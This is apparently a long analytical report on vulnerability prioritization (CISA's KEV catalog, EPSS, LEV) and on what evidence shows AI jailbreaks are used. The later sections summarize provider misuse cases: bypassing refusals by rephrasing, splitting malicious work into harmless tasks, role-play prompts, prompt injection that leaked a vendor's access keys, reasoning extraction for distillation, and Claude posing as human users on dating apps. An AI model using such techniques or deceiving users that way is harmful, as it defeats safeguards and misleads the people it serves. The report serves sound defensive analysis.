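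A better test would follow each flaw before and after CISA lists it, to see whether patching speeds up on that date. Researchers could also compare listed flaws with ones of similar severity that attackers are using but CISA hasn't listed. If the listed flaws still got fixed sooner, that would be much stronger evidence that the catalog itself speeds up patching.

Most organizations miss the catalog's deadlines by a wide margin. They fully fixed only 26% of KEV vulnerabilities in 2025, down from 38% the year before, according to figures from Verizon's 2026 breach report cited by CyberScoop. The median time to a full fix was 43 days, which Tenable reports was 11 days longer than the year before. That median presumably covers only flaws that organizations fixed, so it isn't comparable with Bitsight's 175 days, which also accounts for unfixed ones.

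A study by the security company Qualys suggests that growing workloads are part of the reason. VPN Central's *One billion KEV records show patching teams are working harder* reports that Qualys analyzed more than a billion records of KEV fixes from 10,000 organizations over four years. The organizations were handling 6.5 times as many vulnerabilities as in 2022, but the share of critical flaws still open a week after disclosure rose from 56% to 63% over the same period. Qualys sells tools to automate patching, so it has an interest in this conclusion, though Verizon's figures are consistent with it.

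### What the catalog misses

Since CISA needs evidence of an attack before it lists a flaw, the catalog can't protect the first victims. By CISA's figures in BOD 22-01, attackers used 42% of exploited vulnerabilities on the day of disclosure, 50% within two days and 75% within 28 days. VulnCheck's more recent figure for the first day, 23%, is lower but includes many old flaws. Patches can also come too late. According to an article on Fixed Intel, Qualys looked at 52 vulnerabilities for which attackers had working exploits, and for half of them the exploit existed before any patch. This small group may not be typical.

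The catalog can still help everyone whom attackers haven't reached yet, since a late patch is often worth installing.

CISA aims to list a flaw within 24 hours of getting evidence that attackers have used it, but that evidence may take much longer to reach the agency. Garrity writes that VulnCheck often has evidence "days, months, or even years" before CISA adds a flaw, though he gives no count. On November 25, 2026, CISA added two flaws with 2023 identifiers, both in a Danfoss refrigeration controller. The identifiers alone don't show whether attackers had just started using the flaws or CISA had just learned of the attacks.

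Comparisons with two European catalogs suggest that CISA rarely lists an exploited flaw much later than other public bodies do. 0dayNews' *KEV Catalog Comparison & Coverage* compares CISA's list with those of ENISA, the European Union's cybersecurity agency, and CIRCL, a response center in Luxembourg. Of the 25 flaws that both CISA and CIRCL listed, CISA listed 19 first. Of the 72 that both CISA and ENISA listed, ENISA listed 16 first, and the other 56 appeared in both catalogs on the same day. But some of ENISA's entries carry CISA's label, so the two lists aren't independent. At the end of November 2026, the European catalogs contained only 25 flaws that CISA's did not.

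The gap is much wider when CISA's catalog is compared with collections that have a lower bar for inclusion. By KBY Technologies' monthly figures, CISA added 146 flaws in the first half of 2026, while VulnCheck counted 495 newly exploited ones. At least 349 of VulnCheck's flaws were therefore not among CISA's additions in those six months, although CISA may have added some since. The whole KEV catalog today is 13% of the size of the Cyentia Institute's 2024 count of exploited vulnerabilities.

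Besides harmless scanning, these larger collections probably include some attacks too minor to matter to a federal agency, so CISA isn't necessarily wrong to leave out the flaws involved. The catalog has low coverage, in the previous section's terms, but very high efficiency, because attackers have targeted nearly every flaw in it. NIST researchers have proposed a statistic, LEV, that could help estimate how many exploited flaws such lists miss.

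A flaw's absence from the catalog is therefore weak evidence that the flaw is safe. Wiley Rein criticizes BOD 26-04 for not dealing with flaws that attackers use before CISA lists them or flaws that have no patch. The criticism is fair for flaws without a patch but only partly right for unlisted ones, because agencies have three days to fix an unlisted flaw on an exposed machine if attackers could automate the attack and take total control, whether or not anyone has reported an attack.

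## How is exploitation predicted before it is observed?

The Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS) estimates how likely attackers are to exploit a vulnerability by comparing it with thousands they have already exploited. FIRST publishes the scores daily for free. In the developers' tests, a team that patches by EPSS can fix as many exploited vulnerabilities as one that patches by CVSS, with about an eighth of the work. An independent test on newly published vulnerabilities gave weaker results.

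### What a score means

An EPSS score is the estimated probability that someone will detect at least one attempt to exploit a particular CVE in the next 30 days. Each score has a percentile, the share of vulnerabilities with the same score or a lower one, according to FIRST's *Frequently Asked Questions*. In an example from GitHub (2024), a vulnerability with a score of 90.534% at the 95th percentile has about a 91% chance of being exploited in the next 30 days and is more likely to be exploited than about 95% of other vulnerabilities.

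A flaw's percentile can be far higher than its predicted probability of exploitation, because most scores are close to zero. On one test date in 2022, only 7.3% of CVEs had a score of 8.8% or more, so a flaw with a 9% chance of exploitation was at about the 93rd percentile. Anyone who mistakes the percentile for the probability will badly overestimate the danger.

The probability also refers to an exploitation attempt anywhere the system's sensors can detect one, so a score of 90% doesn't mean that a particular hospital has a 90% chance of being targeted.

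### From attack records to a probability

The model needs examples of flaws that attackers did and didn't try to exploit. *Enhancing Vulnerability Prioritization* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2023), which describes version 3, gives the fullest account of how the developers get them. Fortinet, AlienVault, the Shadowserver Foundation and GreyNoise supplied the evidence. They run honeypots and systems that check network traffic for known attacks. Between July 2016 and December 2022, they detected attempts to exploit 12,243 of the 192,035 published CVEs. An attempt counted even if it failed or the target wasn't vulnerable.

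Version 3 also used 1,477 features for every CVE, facts that might help predict an attack. More than a thousand of them record which vendor's product is affected. Others cover the type of flaw, words in the CVE's description, its CVSS base metrics, its age, mentions on Twitter and whether exploit code is public.

FIRST's *The EPSS Model* explains that EPSS uses a listing in the KEV catalog as a feature but doesn't count it as evidence of an attack, because the developers need to know the dates of attacks.

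The model is a set of gradient-boosted decision trees. Each tree sorts CVEs into groups through a series of questions, such as whether exploit code is public and whether an attacker needs an account, and assigns an estimate to each group. The training program builds the trees one at a time and fits each new tree to the errors of the earlier ones. To score a CVE, the model adds the estimates from all the trees and converts the total to a probability. Because each question in a tree depends on the answers to earlier ones, the model can give public exploit code a lot of weight for one kind of flaw and very little for another. Jacobs and colleagues also tried a neural network, which did slightly worse.

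Each day, an automated system updates the features and calculates new scores. According to F5 Labs, one of the partners that share attack data, recent attacks are part of the training data but not of these daily inputs, so a new wave of attacks doesn't raise a score directly.

FIRST gives two reasons for leaving recent attacks out of the model's inputs. Some partners sell their attack data, and scores that rose after every attack would reveal that data. The model would also rely so heavily on recent attacks that it would give very low scores to flaws with no recorded attacks, even though the sensors may have missed some.

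### Coverage and efficiency

The EPSS developers judge a patching rule by coverage and efficiency, the two measures applied earlier to the CVSS rules:

coverage = exploited flaws the rule selects ÷ all exploited flaws

efficiency = exploited flaws the rule selects ÷ all flaws the rule selects

A flaw counts as exploited here if at least one attempt to exploit it is recorded in the 30 days after scoring. Suppose a team has 1,000 open flaws and attackers exploit 40 of them in that period. The team's rule selects 50 flaws, including 30 of those 40. Its coverage, the share of exploited flaws that it selects, is 30 ÷ 40, or 75%. Its efficiency, the share of selected flaws that are exploited, is 30 ÷ 50, or 60%. If the team relaxes the rule to select 200 flaws, including 38 of the 40, coverage rises to 95% but efficiency drops to 19%.

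A third measure, effort, is the share of all flaws that the rule selects. It was 5% for the first rule and 20% for the second. FIRST cites research that most organizations can fix an average of 10 to 15% of their open vulnerabilities in a month, so the second rule may select more flaws than this team can fix.

FIRST compared two rules using the 139,473 CVEs that had CVSS version 3 scores on October 1, 2023. Attackers tried to exploit 3,852 of them over the next 30 days.

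| Fix every flaw with... | Flaws selected | Exploited flaws among them | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| a CVSS score of 7 or more | 80,024 | 3,166 | 82.2% | 4.0% |
| an EPSS score of 10% or more | 3,735 | 2,435 | 63.2% | 65.2% |

The EPSS rule misses 731 exploited flaws that the CVSS rule catches, but it takes less than a twentieth of the work. FIRST doesn't recommend 10% or any other threshold, because the right one depends on how much an organization can patch and how much risk it accepts.

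### The test of version 3

For their main test, Jacobs and colleagues trained the model on data up to October 31, 2022, used it to score every CVE as of December 1, and compared the scores with the attacks of the next 30 days. Nearly 8,000 CVEs had recorded exploitation attempts in that period, so picking CVEs at random would have been about 4% efficient. The table shows each scoring system at the threshold that best balanced coverage and efficiency, along with two simpler rules. Metasploit is a free toolkit of ready-made exploits for security testers, which attackers can also use.

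| Fix every flaw with... | Effort | Coverage | Efficiency |
|---|---|---|---|
| a CVSS score of 9.7 or more | 13.7% | 32.3% | 6.5% |
| an entry in the KEV catalog | 0.5% | 5.9% | 53.2% |
| an exploit in Metasploit | about 1% | 14.9% | 60.5% |
| an EPSS version 1 score of 20% or more | 2.9% | 31.1% | 43% |
| an EPSS version 2 score of 16% or more | 4% | 44.8% | 45.5% |
| an EPSS version 3 score of 36% or more | 3.5% | 67.8% | 78.5% |

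Patching every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more would have covered 82.1% of the exploited flaws, but it would have meant fixing 58.1% of all CVEs. With EPSS version 3, a team could have reached the same coverage by fixing 7.3% of all CVEs.

The figure for the KEV catalog looks low because this test counts only attempts in one month, and the sensors recorded none that month for almost half of the listed flaws. Attackers have used nearly every flaw in the catalog at some time.

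The probabilities were also accurate on average. Their Brier score, the mean squared difference between the predicted probability and the outcome (0 or 1), where lower is better, was 0.0162. Giving every flaw the same 4% probability would have scored about 0.039.

But the test was easier than predicting attacks on new flaws. The final model's training data included the earlier history of most of the CVEs in the test, and attackers often return to flaws they have used before. The training data and the test results also came from the same partners' sensors. If the sensors consistently missed some kind of attack, the model would have given low scores to the flaws used in those attacks, and the test would have counted the low scores as correct.

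### Versions 4 and 5

*Exploit Prediction Scoring System (EPSS)* (Jacobs, Romanosky and colleagues, 2019) proposed predicting whether a vulnerability would be exploited within a year of disclosure. Version 1 of EPSS used 16 features, few enough to fit in a spreadsheet. Version 2 switched to decision trees and to predicting exploitation within 30 days, which is closer to how often organizations install patches.

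Empirical Security, which employs Jacobs and now trains the model, describes the March 2025 release in *Introducing EPSS v4*. Version 4 added evidence from malware and from software that monitors individual computers, and its sources recorded exploitation attempts against about 12,000 vulnerabilities a month. Patching every flaw with a CVSS score of 7 or more took 50.7% effort and covered 74.6% of the exploited flaws, with about 6% efficiency. Version 4 reached roughly the same coverage with 6% effort and 47% efficiency.

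The current version, version 5, was released on June 15, 2026, and scores more than 318,000 CVEs. Empirical Security's *EPSS V5 Is Here* reports that it achieved 0.633 on data from May 2026, compared with 0.514 for version 4, on a measure that rewards ranking exploited flaws above others. A perfect ranking would get 1 and a random one about 0.025. Jacobs and colleagues reported 0.78 for version 3 on what appears to be the same measure. The lower figure for version 5 doesn't mean the model has got worse, because the result depends on which attacks the sensors record and how common those attacks are, and both have changed since 2022.

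In *Ties at the Top*, Martinuz and Ceravolo (2026) ran an independent, harder test of version 4. They scored CVEs published between March 17 and December 31, 2025, each as of 30 days after its publication. They then took the top 5% by EPSS and the top 5% by CVSS, and counted how many in each group CISA added to the KEV catalog within the next 180 days. Flaws that CISA had already listed didn't count.

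EPSS found 16 of the 40 flaws that CISA later listed, and CVSS found 5. Most places in the CVSS group depended on how the researchers broke ties, because so many flaws scored exactly 9.8, but even the most favorable tie-breaking would have found only 9. For CVEs from the first three months of 2026, EPSS found 3 of 11 and CVSS found 4. This second result doesn't show which is better, because the numbers are small and breaking ties differently could have given CVSS anything from 1 to 5.

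Even in the 2025 group, EPSS missed 24 of the 40 flaws. EPSS predicts attacks that sensors detect, not later KEV listings, so some of the missed flaws may have been exploited in attacks the sensors wouldn't detect. Still, the result suggests that a security team shouldn't expect EPSS to match its 2022 test coverage on newly published flaws.

### What public exploit code contributes

Public exploit code had the largest average effect on the score of any feature group in version 3. Jacobs and colleagues measured this with SHAP values, which divide a prediction among the features that produced it. The single feature with the largest effect was the number of references in the CVE record, which probably reflects how much attention a flaw has received. An entry in Exploit-DB ranked fourth.

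The model combines two of the three signals from the first section by using public availability to estimate future use. This doesn't show that publishing an exploit causes attacks, because researchers may write exploits for flaws that would attract attackers anyway, or publish them after attacks have begun.

Public exploits also differ in how much they help an attacker. The Metasploit rule had an efficiency of 60.5%, compared with 5% for Exploit-DB in Allodi and Massacci's 2013 counts. The two studies used different data and periods, but a reliable tool is probably a much stronger warning of exploitation than a rough demonstration.

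Many exploits now appear on GitHub, where quality varies widely. In 2022, GitHub gained 1,591 exploits, compared with 196 for Exploit-DB and 94 for Metasploit. Version 3 recorded only whether a CVE had an exploit on GitHub. *GitHub Engagement Signals for CVE Prioritization* (Akhoundali, Rietveld and Gadyatskaya, 2026) proposed measuring an exploit's popularity by how many people bookmark or copy it. Version 5 includes a modified form of this measure and a better classifier for recognizing exploit code.

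### Estimating past exploitation from old scores

EPSS predicts future attacks, but a series of old scores may also help estimate whether attackers have already used a flaw. Mell and Spring (2025), in *Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities*, a paper published by NIST, propose a formula for this called LEV. It divides the time since a CVE's first EPSS score into 30-day windows and takes the score at the start of each one:

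LEV ≥ 1 − (1 − p₁) × (1 − p₂) × ... × (1 − pₙ)

Here p₁ is the score for the first window and pₙ is the score for the last. If the last window is shorter than 30 days, the formula reduces its score in proportion. Each term in brackets is the chance of no recorded attempt in one window. Multiplying them gives the chance of no recorded attempt in any window, and subtracting the result from 1 gives the chance of at least one.

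With scores of 10%, 20% and 10%, for example, LEV is 1 − 0.9 × 0.8 × 0.9, or about 35%. Low scores can produce a high LEV over time. Mell and Spring calculate an LEV of 70% for CVE-2023-1730, a flaw in a WordPress plugin, although none of its 20 scores was above 16%.

"Likely Exploited Vulnerabilities" presents LEV as a lower bound, which is why the formula has a ≥ sign. EPSS doesn't take recorded attacks into account, and a flaw that attackers have used before is more likely to be used again, so its true probability of exploitation should be higher than its EPSS score.

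Each term in the LEV formula should be the chance of no attack in a window given that there were none in the earlier windows. But an EPSS score is an average over similar flaws, including those already under attack, so it is likely to be too high for a flaw with no attacks so far. Suppose attackers use one flaw in a group of 20 every month and never use the other 19. If the model has no data that distinguishes the flaws, it gives each a score of 5%. After 20 months, attackers have still used only 5% of the group, but LEV is 64% for every flaw in it.

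The totals also suggest that LEV can be too high. The LEV values for all 273,979 CVEs in January 2025 added up to an estimated 39,925 flaws with recorded exploitation, or 14.6%. The Cyentia Institute had found fewer than 14,000 in 2024. Unnoticed attacks can't explain the difference, because LEV estimates how many flaws have *recorded* attempts. Mell and Spring acknowledge that the older scores are less accurate. Version 1 scores probably add to the overestimate, because they covered a whole year and the formula treats them as covering 30 days. For CVEs published since version 3 began, the total was 1,006 out of 66,125, or 1.5%, which is more believable.

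Mell and Spring recognize that the results could be inaccurate if the scores are too high or the windows aren't independent. They don't know the margin of error, because testing LEV would require exploitation data that isn't public.

Mell and Spring see LEV mainly as a way to check lists of exploited vulnerabilities, such as the KEV catalog. The sum of the LEV values for all CVEs within a list's scope estimates how many entries the list should have. Several hundred flaws had an LEV of almost 1, and many of them weren't on the lists they checked. CISA could usefully investigate these flaws, but some may be outside the catalog's scope, and for others the sensors may have recorded only harmless scanning.

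LEV is much less useful for finding the rest of the missing flaws. Even a list of every CVE with an LEV above 10% would include at most 60% of the KEV catalog. Most flaws have a very low LEV, and there are so many of these low-scoring flaws that attackers will have exploited a fair number.

Mell and Spring also suggest that teams treat the EPSS score of any flaw in the KEV catalog as 100%. Risk Based Prioritization's *Introduction to LEV* calls this "fundamentally flawed", because past exploitation doesn't guarantee exploitation in the next 30 days. The KEV catalog's 53.2% efficiency in the 2022 test supports this objection. But Mell and Spring acknowledge changing the goal to include fixing flaws that attackers have used before. That goal is sensible, but the resulting number is no longer the probability of exploitation in the next 30 days.

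### Do the scores come too late?

*EPSS Score Is Predictive, but Late* (Netzer, 2026) argues that EPSS doesn't give an early warning. Netzer, who works for Nucleus Security, followed the scores of 22 flaws that CISA added to the KEV catalog between October 2025 and March 2026. The median change in score was 121 times larger after the listing than before it, and all 22 scores rose on the second day after listing. A public proof of concept rarely moved a score much by itself. Only one score, for a flaw in the management software HPE OneView, rose sharply before CISA listed the flaw.

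The timing of the jump isn't surprising, because a KEV listing is one of the model's inputs. The small change in scores before the listing matters more, because attackers were already using at least 8 of the 22 flaws. However, the sample is small, and Nucleus Security sells a product that it presents as an earlier warning.

EPSS sometimes gives early warning. Martinuz and Ceravolo describe a flaw, CVE-2025-68613, whose score was 3.5% a week after publication and 63.8% after 30 days. CISA listed it more than seven weeks later.

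FIRST replies that EPSS is "pre-threat intelligence" for flaws with no evidence of exploitation, and that evidence of exploitation should override the score whenever it exists. This is good advice for anyone who has that evidence, such as the hospital with attacks in its logs, but it doesn't help the first victims if the score is still low when the attacks begin.

### Attacks the sensors miss, and harm the score leaves out

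Most of the sensors behind version 3 can detect only attacks that someone has programmed them to recognize. They also tend to be on the internet-facing edge of an organization's network, so they are worse at detecting attacks on medical devices, industrial equipment and cars, or attacks that require physical access. Jacobs and colleagues accept this and claim only that their data represent mass exploitation. Version 4 added evidence from malware and individual computers, which should help with some of these attacks. Some recorded attempts come from researchers instead of criminals. Jacobs and colleagues believe the share is small but can't measure it.

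Attackers could also try to manipulate the scores, such as by posting fake exploits, or target flaws because their scores are low. In 2023, Jacobs and colleagues knew of no evidence of either, and they expected the variety of data sources to limit the effect of fake data.

EPSS also leaves out how much harm an attack would do. If the hospital's records flaw and its appointments flaw both scored 20%, EPSS would rank them equally, although the records flaw is far more severe. FIRST's *What is EPSS?* advises never treating a score as a measure of risk, but FIRST has no single formula for combining EPSS with CVSS.

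### What a model like EPSS needs

EPSS depends on every flaw it scores having a stable identifier, the CVE ID, which lets its developers match an exploit on GitHub, a description in a database and an attack on a honeypot to the same flaw. CERT/CC points out that EPSS is therefore of little use to software vendors and many bug bounty programs, which often have to prioritize flaws that have no public identifier yet or will never get one. Even Log4Shell couldn't have had an EPSS score until December 10, 2021, the day after it became public.

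The model also needs many past cases in which the developers know whether attackers used a flaw. Attackers use only a small share of flaws, so collecting thousands of exploited examples meant tracking nearly 200,000 CVEs. A simpler model may need fewer cases. Version 1 used 16 features, and in the 2022 test it had almost the same coverage as CVSS and more than six times the efficiency. The patterns also have to last long enough to be useful. They do in software, where the accuracy of version 3 declined only slightly over two years.

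Finally, several organizations have to share what their sensors detect, because each one sees only the attacks that reach its own network or customers. The partners behind version 3 had hundreds of thousands of sensors between them. Anyone can look up a score for free, but outsiders can't check the records behind it, because some partners let FIRST use their data only if it stays private.

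## What evidence shows that a jailbreak is being used?

The best evidence comes from AI providers' investigations of suspicious accounts. Investigators can often tell what someone was using a model for, and sometimes who they were. They rarely identify the jailbreak precisely enough to count how often attackers use it. Some of the most harmful cases didn't need a jailbreak.

### AI products also have ordinary software flaws

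The programs around a model, such as those that connect it to files and databases, have ordinary vulnerabilities with CVE identifiers and EPSS scores. A few are in the KEV catalog. In 2026 the security company Expel was tracking more than 1,250 CVEs in AI products from 50 vendors.

Of these, 121 are in Langflow, a free tool for building AI applications. CISA added one of them, CVE-2026-33017, to the KEV catalog on March 25, 2026, and its EPSS score was 99.84% when Expel checked. The flaw let people run code on a Langflow server without logging in, and an update fixes it. Exploiting it doesn't require persuading a model to do anything. Expel also lists 50 CVEs for Anthropic's Claude, all in the tools around the model, such as the coding agent Claude Code, so none is a jailbreak of the model itself.

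Expel found evidence of exploitation for 4.2% of the AI CVEs. The figure is rough, because Expel counts proofs of concept and EPSS scores as evidence, as well as attacks. Expel also lists exactly three such flaws for nine of the ten products it examines, so the lists look more like shortlists than full counts.

Prompt injection is another kind of attack, in which someone hides instructions in material that a model will read, such as a web page, and the model follows them against its user's wishes. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026), a report on people it has banned, describes a Russian-speaking criminal who used prompt injection to make an AI vendor's automated testing system hand over the vendor's access keys for several AI services. The vendor could notice and report that attack, but when someone jailbreaks a model from their own account, often only that person and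 the provider can notice.

### Four steps from attempt to harm

"Using" a jailbreak can mean any of four things:

- **Attempt:** someone sends a prompt designed to get past the safeguards.
- **Bypass:** the safeguards don't stop it, and the model does what it should have refused.
- **Harmful output:** the result would actually help someone cause harm, instead of being harmless material that the provider blocks as a precaution.
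- **Harm:** someone uses the output, and other people suffer for it.

A weapons group in northern Yemen got through the first three steps. Anthropic blocked many of the group's requests, but the group still used Claude to develop guidance software for rockets. The group then test-fired a guided rocket. The test apparently failed, because within hours the group asked Claude to explain the failure.

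Since CISA counts a failed attack as exploitation, the closest match to the KEV standard is a malicious attempt with a technique known to work. Testing a jailbreak on a harmless question is more like scanning, which CISA doesn't count.

A provider might still want to wait until a jailbreak gets past its safeguards before calling it exploited. If only the provider runs the model, a failed jailbreak is mostly evidence that the safeguards are working. Software attacks are different because one that fails on a company's patched server may still work on thousands of unpatched servers elsewhere.

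CISA's test of whether the attacker had the system owner's permission doesn't help much with jailbreaks, because anyone with an account is allowed to send prompts. Whether the use is malicious depends on its purpose, and many people try jailbreaks out of curiosity or to report them.

A June 2026 jailbreak of Fable 5 led to export controls and a shutdown of almost three weeks, although no attacker was reported to have used it. Researchers at Amazon got the model to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code demonstrating an exploit. The US government imposed the controls after learning of their report, and Anthropic took the model offline. Anthropic's tests later showed that even much weaker models could write the same demonstration. In September, Anthropic reported that it had found no malicious cyber activity on Fable 5.

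### What each kind of evidence can show

**Logs and classifier flags.** A provider's logs can record the first three steps, but a classifier flag is weak evidence of malicious use. Many flagged requests only fall within Anthropic's safety margin, and even those that look dangerous, such as a request to develop an exploit, can be routine work for security professionals. Anthropic writes that legitimate and harmful use differ in these cases by who is doing the work and with what authorization, and a prompt may not reveal either. OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* explains that the company can dismiss flagged activity as low-risk or as no violation of its rules.

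Flags also miss the jailbreaks that matter most, because a classifier doesn't flag a jailbreak that fools it. A record of blocked prompts therefore contains mostly failed attempts, and the provider needs another way to find the successful ones. Anthropic also monitors for misuse after conversations take place, which gives it another chance to find them.

**Account investigations.** According to Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence*, the company's investigations start with leads from its detection tools, its enforcement team, partners or public sources. One began with a tip from All Eyes on Wagner, a project that had investigated a Russian-funded radio station in the Central African Republic. The tip led Anthropic to an account producing propaganda for the station.

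Investigators can read a whole series of conversations, so they have a much better chance of working out someone's purpose than a classifier does. But they can examine only a small, selective sample. Anthropic analyzed 832 accounts it had banned for malicious cyber activity between March 2025 and March 2026, chosen from a larger number of bans because it had enough detail about what those accounts did. It classified their activity using MITRE ATT&CK, a standard catalog of cyberattack methods. This shows which parts of an attack people wanted Claude's help with, but not which jailbreaks they used, if any.

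People post jailbreaks in public collections on forums and in code archives. Anthropic's draft severity scale gives these publicly available jailbreaks the highest score for discoverability. But a jailbreak's presence in a collection doesn't show that anyone has used it maliciously, or even that it still works. Thousands of people may try a popular one out of curiosity, without any of them using it to commit a crime.

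**Sales of bypass tools.** If criminals pay for a way around safeguards, there is at least some demand for it. An advertisement is much weaker evidence, because the seller may be lying. Anthropic found a group that sold cheap access to Claude but secretly passed its customers' requests to a different model and stole their login details. Many sellers offer only access to an account. This helps people whom the provider has banned or doesn't serve, but it doesn't get past the model's safeguards.

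**Incident reports.** Victims and the people who help them can document harm, but they usually can't tell what part an AI model played. In July 2026, Microsoft described CaptiveCrunch, its name for a method of stealing data and delivering malware. Anthropic has linked the method to a group that took over hotel Wi-Fi systems to infect guests' devices, and could see that the group used Claude at every stage of its operations. A guest with an infected phone could not have known that a model had helped, let alone whether anyone had jailbroken it.

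### Cases with and without a jailbreak

Anthropic's September 2026 report covers activity that the company stopped between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic picked the most notable and novel cases, so they don't show how common any kind of misuse is, but they illustrate how much a provider can learn about the technique used.

In one case, Anthropic banned three accounts that it linked to Chinese police and state security bodies. Claude refused one user's request for a weekly report of the kind that authorities use to suppress protest. The user prompted again and got guidance that named ten private citizens to target for "control", including by monitoring them closely and stopping them from filing complaints. The user had bypassed a refusal and got harmful output, though Anthropic doesn't report what happened to the ten people. The user of another account got similar help over many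 sessions without any intervention, so had no refusal to bypass.

Anthropic doesn't explain what changed between the refused prompt and the successful one. "Ask again differently" is too vague to track, since ordinary users often rephrase requests. One of the accounts also wrote a manual with a more specific technique, telling colleagues to have Claude play an intelligence analyst. But Anthropic says it is now tracking the "digital signatures" of the people involved, which would help it recognize those people but not the technique.

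Claude refused nine out of ten openly malicious requests from an Iranian user who was building malware and fake login pages, so the user split the work into small web development tasks that each looked harmless. The safeguards were less consistent against these tasks. The rocket group in Yemen also hid what its software was for and spread the work over many sessions.

Splitting a task across prompts is a recognizable family of techniques, but instances of it are hard to count. No single prompt contains the evidence, so a provider has to connect requests across sessions, and the Iranian user had spread them over 16 organization accounts. The indicators Anthropic published to help others recognize this operation describe the malware and its network traffic, not the prompts.

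The clearest evidence of a jailbreak technique in repeated use comes from distillation, in which a company trains its own model on the outputs of a better one. Providers hide much of a model's reasoning partly to prevent this. Anthropic found that an AI lab had sent Claude more than 12,000 test requests, each trying a different technique for extracting the hidden reasoning. Most failed, but the lab then used the successful techniques in a larger campaign. Anthropic saw both the testing and the later use, a process similar to how attackers develop and use a software exploit.

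In the largest campaign, which Anthropic attributes to people affiliated with the Chinese company Alibaba, every request included the same added instruction to write out the reasoning. Fixed text like this is about the closest thing in a jailbreak to the patterns that network sensors use to recognize an exploit. Anthropic counted more than 151 million exchanges in the campaign between May and July 2026.

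OpenAI's *Disrupting a coordinated model-distillation campaign*, published in September 2026, describes operators who manipulated their conversations with OpenAI's models to extract protected reasoning, without breaking any encryption or getting into a database. The earliest activity that OpenAI saw was in the first week of July.

Distillation may be unusually easy to detect because it takes an enormous number of requests, while someone who needs help with one weapon may need to get past the safeguards only a few times. Providers also have a commercial reason to investigate and publicize distillation, since competitors can use it to copy their models. Anthropic argues that distillation is also a safety risk because a copied model can gain dangerous abilities without the safeguards.

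Other serious misuse required no jailbreak. A Chinese app studio ran more than 20 dating apps on which Claude posed as human users. In two weeks of April 2026, over 4,700 invented characters talked to at least 25,000 people. The studio's instructions to Claude looked like those for an ordinary role-playing app, and no single conversation revealed the fraud. Claude stayed in character in nearly every exchange Anthropic sampled. Because the studio did not need to get past a refusal, even a complete record of jailbreaks would have missed this operation.

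When the safeguards on stronger models hold, other people switch to weaker or more permissive ones. A researcher outside the US spent weeks planning experiments on adapting bird flu to mammals, but Anthropic's biology classifiers limited the work to two of the company's weakest models. The developer of another service, which virologists used, programmed it to automatically use a competitor's more permissive model for requests that Claude would refuse.

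Attackers can also copy each other's methods without copying a jailbreak. In November 2025, Anthropic described a suspected state-sponsored group that used AI to carry out attacks largely autonomously. By September 2026, Anthropic had found the same approach among every type of attacker it investigated, helped by free software that coordinates AI agents in an attack. Anthropic describes the spread of this way of organizing attacks, not of a particular prompt for getting past Claude's safeguards.

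OpenAI's recent cases also show that a ban for misuse is not evidence of a jailbreak. *Disrupting AI-enabled “false front” operations* (OpenAI, October 2026) describes banning accounts behind a Russian and an Iranian propaganda campaign. *OpenAI says it disrupted Russian and Iranian influence ops that used ChatGPT* (Antoniuk, 2026) reports that the Russian campaign set up a fake research center and used ChatGPT to create fake leaked documents. Someone could get a model to write such a document without a jailbreak by not mentioning that it will be passed off as real.

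### Why most flags would be false alarms

Malicious use of any one jailbreak is probably rare compared with everything else people do with a popular model. Even a very accurate detector would then produce mostly false alarms.

Suppose a provider handles 10 million conversations a week, and someone uses a particular jailbreak maliciously in 100 of them. A detector catches 90% of these and wrongly flags 0.1% of the others.

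| | Conversations | Flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Malicious use of the jailbreak | 100 | 90 |
| Everything else | 9,999,900 | about 10,000 |

Only 90 of about 10,090 flags are real, or 0.9%. If each flag took five minutes to review, the provider would need about 21 full-time reviewers to find those 90. For half of the flags to be real, the detector could wrongly flag no more than about 9 conversations in a million.

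The number of flags is also a poor measure of whether attackers are using the jailbreak more. If malicious use doubled to 200 conversations, the detector would flag 90 more, an increase of less than 1%. False alarms would typically vary by about 100 from week to week by chance alone, so nobody looking at the total would notice the increase.

Looking at accounts instead of single conversations can help a lot. Suppose each account has 20 conversations a week, and five accounts are responsible for all 100 malicious ones. If the provider investigates only accounts with at least three flags, it will almost certainly find all five. If false alarms are random, it will also investigate, on average, less than one innocent account among the other half a million.

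But false alarms cluster in certain accounts. If just 500 accounts belong to security testers whose normal work sets off the detector several times a week, they will outnumber the attackers by 100 to 1. An attacker can also stay below the three-flag threshold by using many accounts. If the 100 malicious conversations came from 100 different accounts, none would reach it.

Most activity can be innocent even in a group that a provider has good reason to watch. Anthropic searched 30 days of activity associated with institutions of hostile states and found about 35 research efforts. Most were ordinary civilian science, although some had possible military uses.

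### Who can't see what

Outsiders can't search a provider's logs, so they depend on the cases the provider chooses to publish. The provider may have good reasons to leave out details. In its biology cases, Anthropic withheld the names of institutions and countries, some of the biological agents, and the research techniques. Outside researchers can learn from such a report that misuse took place, but they can't check how often it happened or test whether the same jailbreak technique works on another company's model.

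Providers can't see everything either, because some business customers have zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't keep their prompts or the model's answers. Companies with confidential data can legitimately want this, but the service for virologists used it to hide what its users were asking. Anthropic discovered the service after blocking a request about making the chikungunya virus more transmissible that would normally have gone through the service. In May 2026, Anthropic banned the accounts it had linked to the service. The operator was back within days, and users continued to reach Claude through partners with zero data retention.

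Even when a provider has the logs, it may not know whose activity they record. One account that Anthropic investigated was used to resell access to more than a dozen unrelated customers, who exchanged tens of thousands of messages with Claude within days. A French-speaking hacker who attacked political parties used access keys stolen from legitimate customers, so the malicious requests were mixed with the real owners' traffic. Counting accounts could therefore underestimate or overestimate the number of attackers.

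Each provider also sees only its own part of an operation. The dating app studio used models from several companies for different jobs, and OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* (2026) warns that attackers may use different models at different stages. Unless providers share evidence, a jailbreak that someone tests on one model and uses on another may look like harmless experimenting to the first company and a new attack to the second.

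AI providers usually cannot see the last step, harm. Anthropic writes that it can watch people prepare a propaganda campaign on Claude, but cannot see the campaign once it is live. It then relies on public reports and data from other companies to find out whether anyone saw the material.

When people download an open-weight model and run it on their own computers, they may be the only ones who can monitor it. No provider receives the prompts, and users can remove any classifiers that came with the model. Some of the people in Anthropic's report already ran their own models. One used Claude to design a surveillance system for Mali's intelligence service that covers about 25 million SIM cards. The finished system runs on local models, so Anthropic's ban stopped the design work on Claude but did not affect the system. Outsiders may be able to find out that someone has published a jailbreak that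 works on a privately run model, but they have almost no way to find out whether anyone is using it.

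## What do current jailbreak severity ratings measure?

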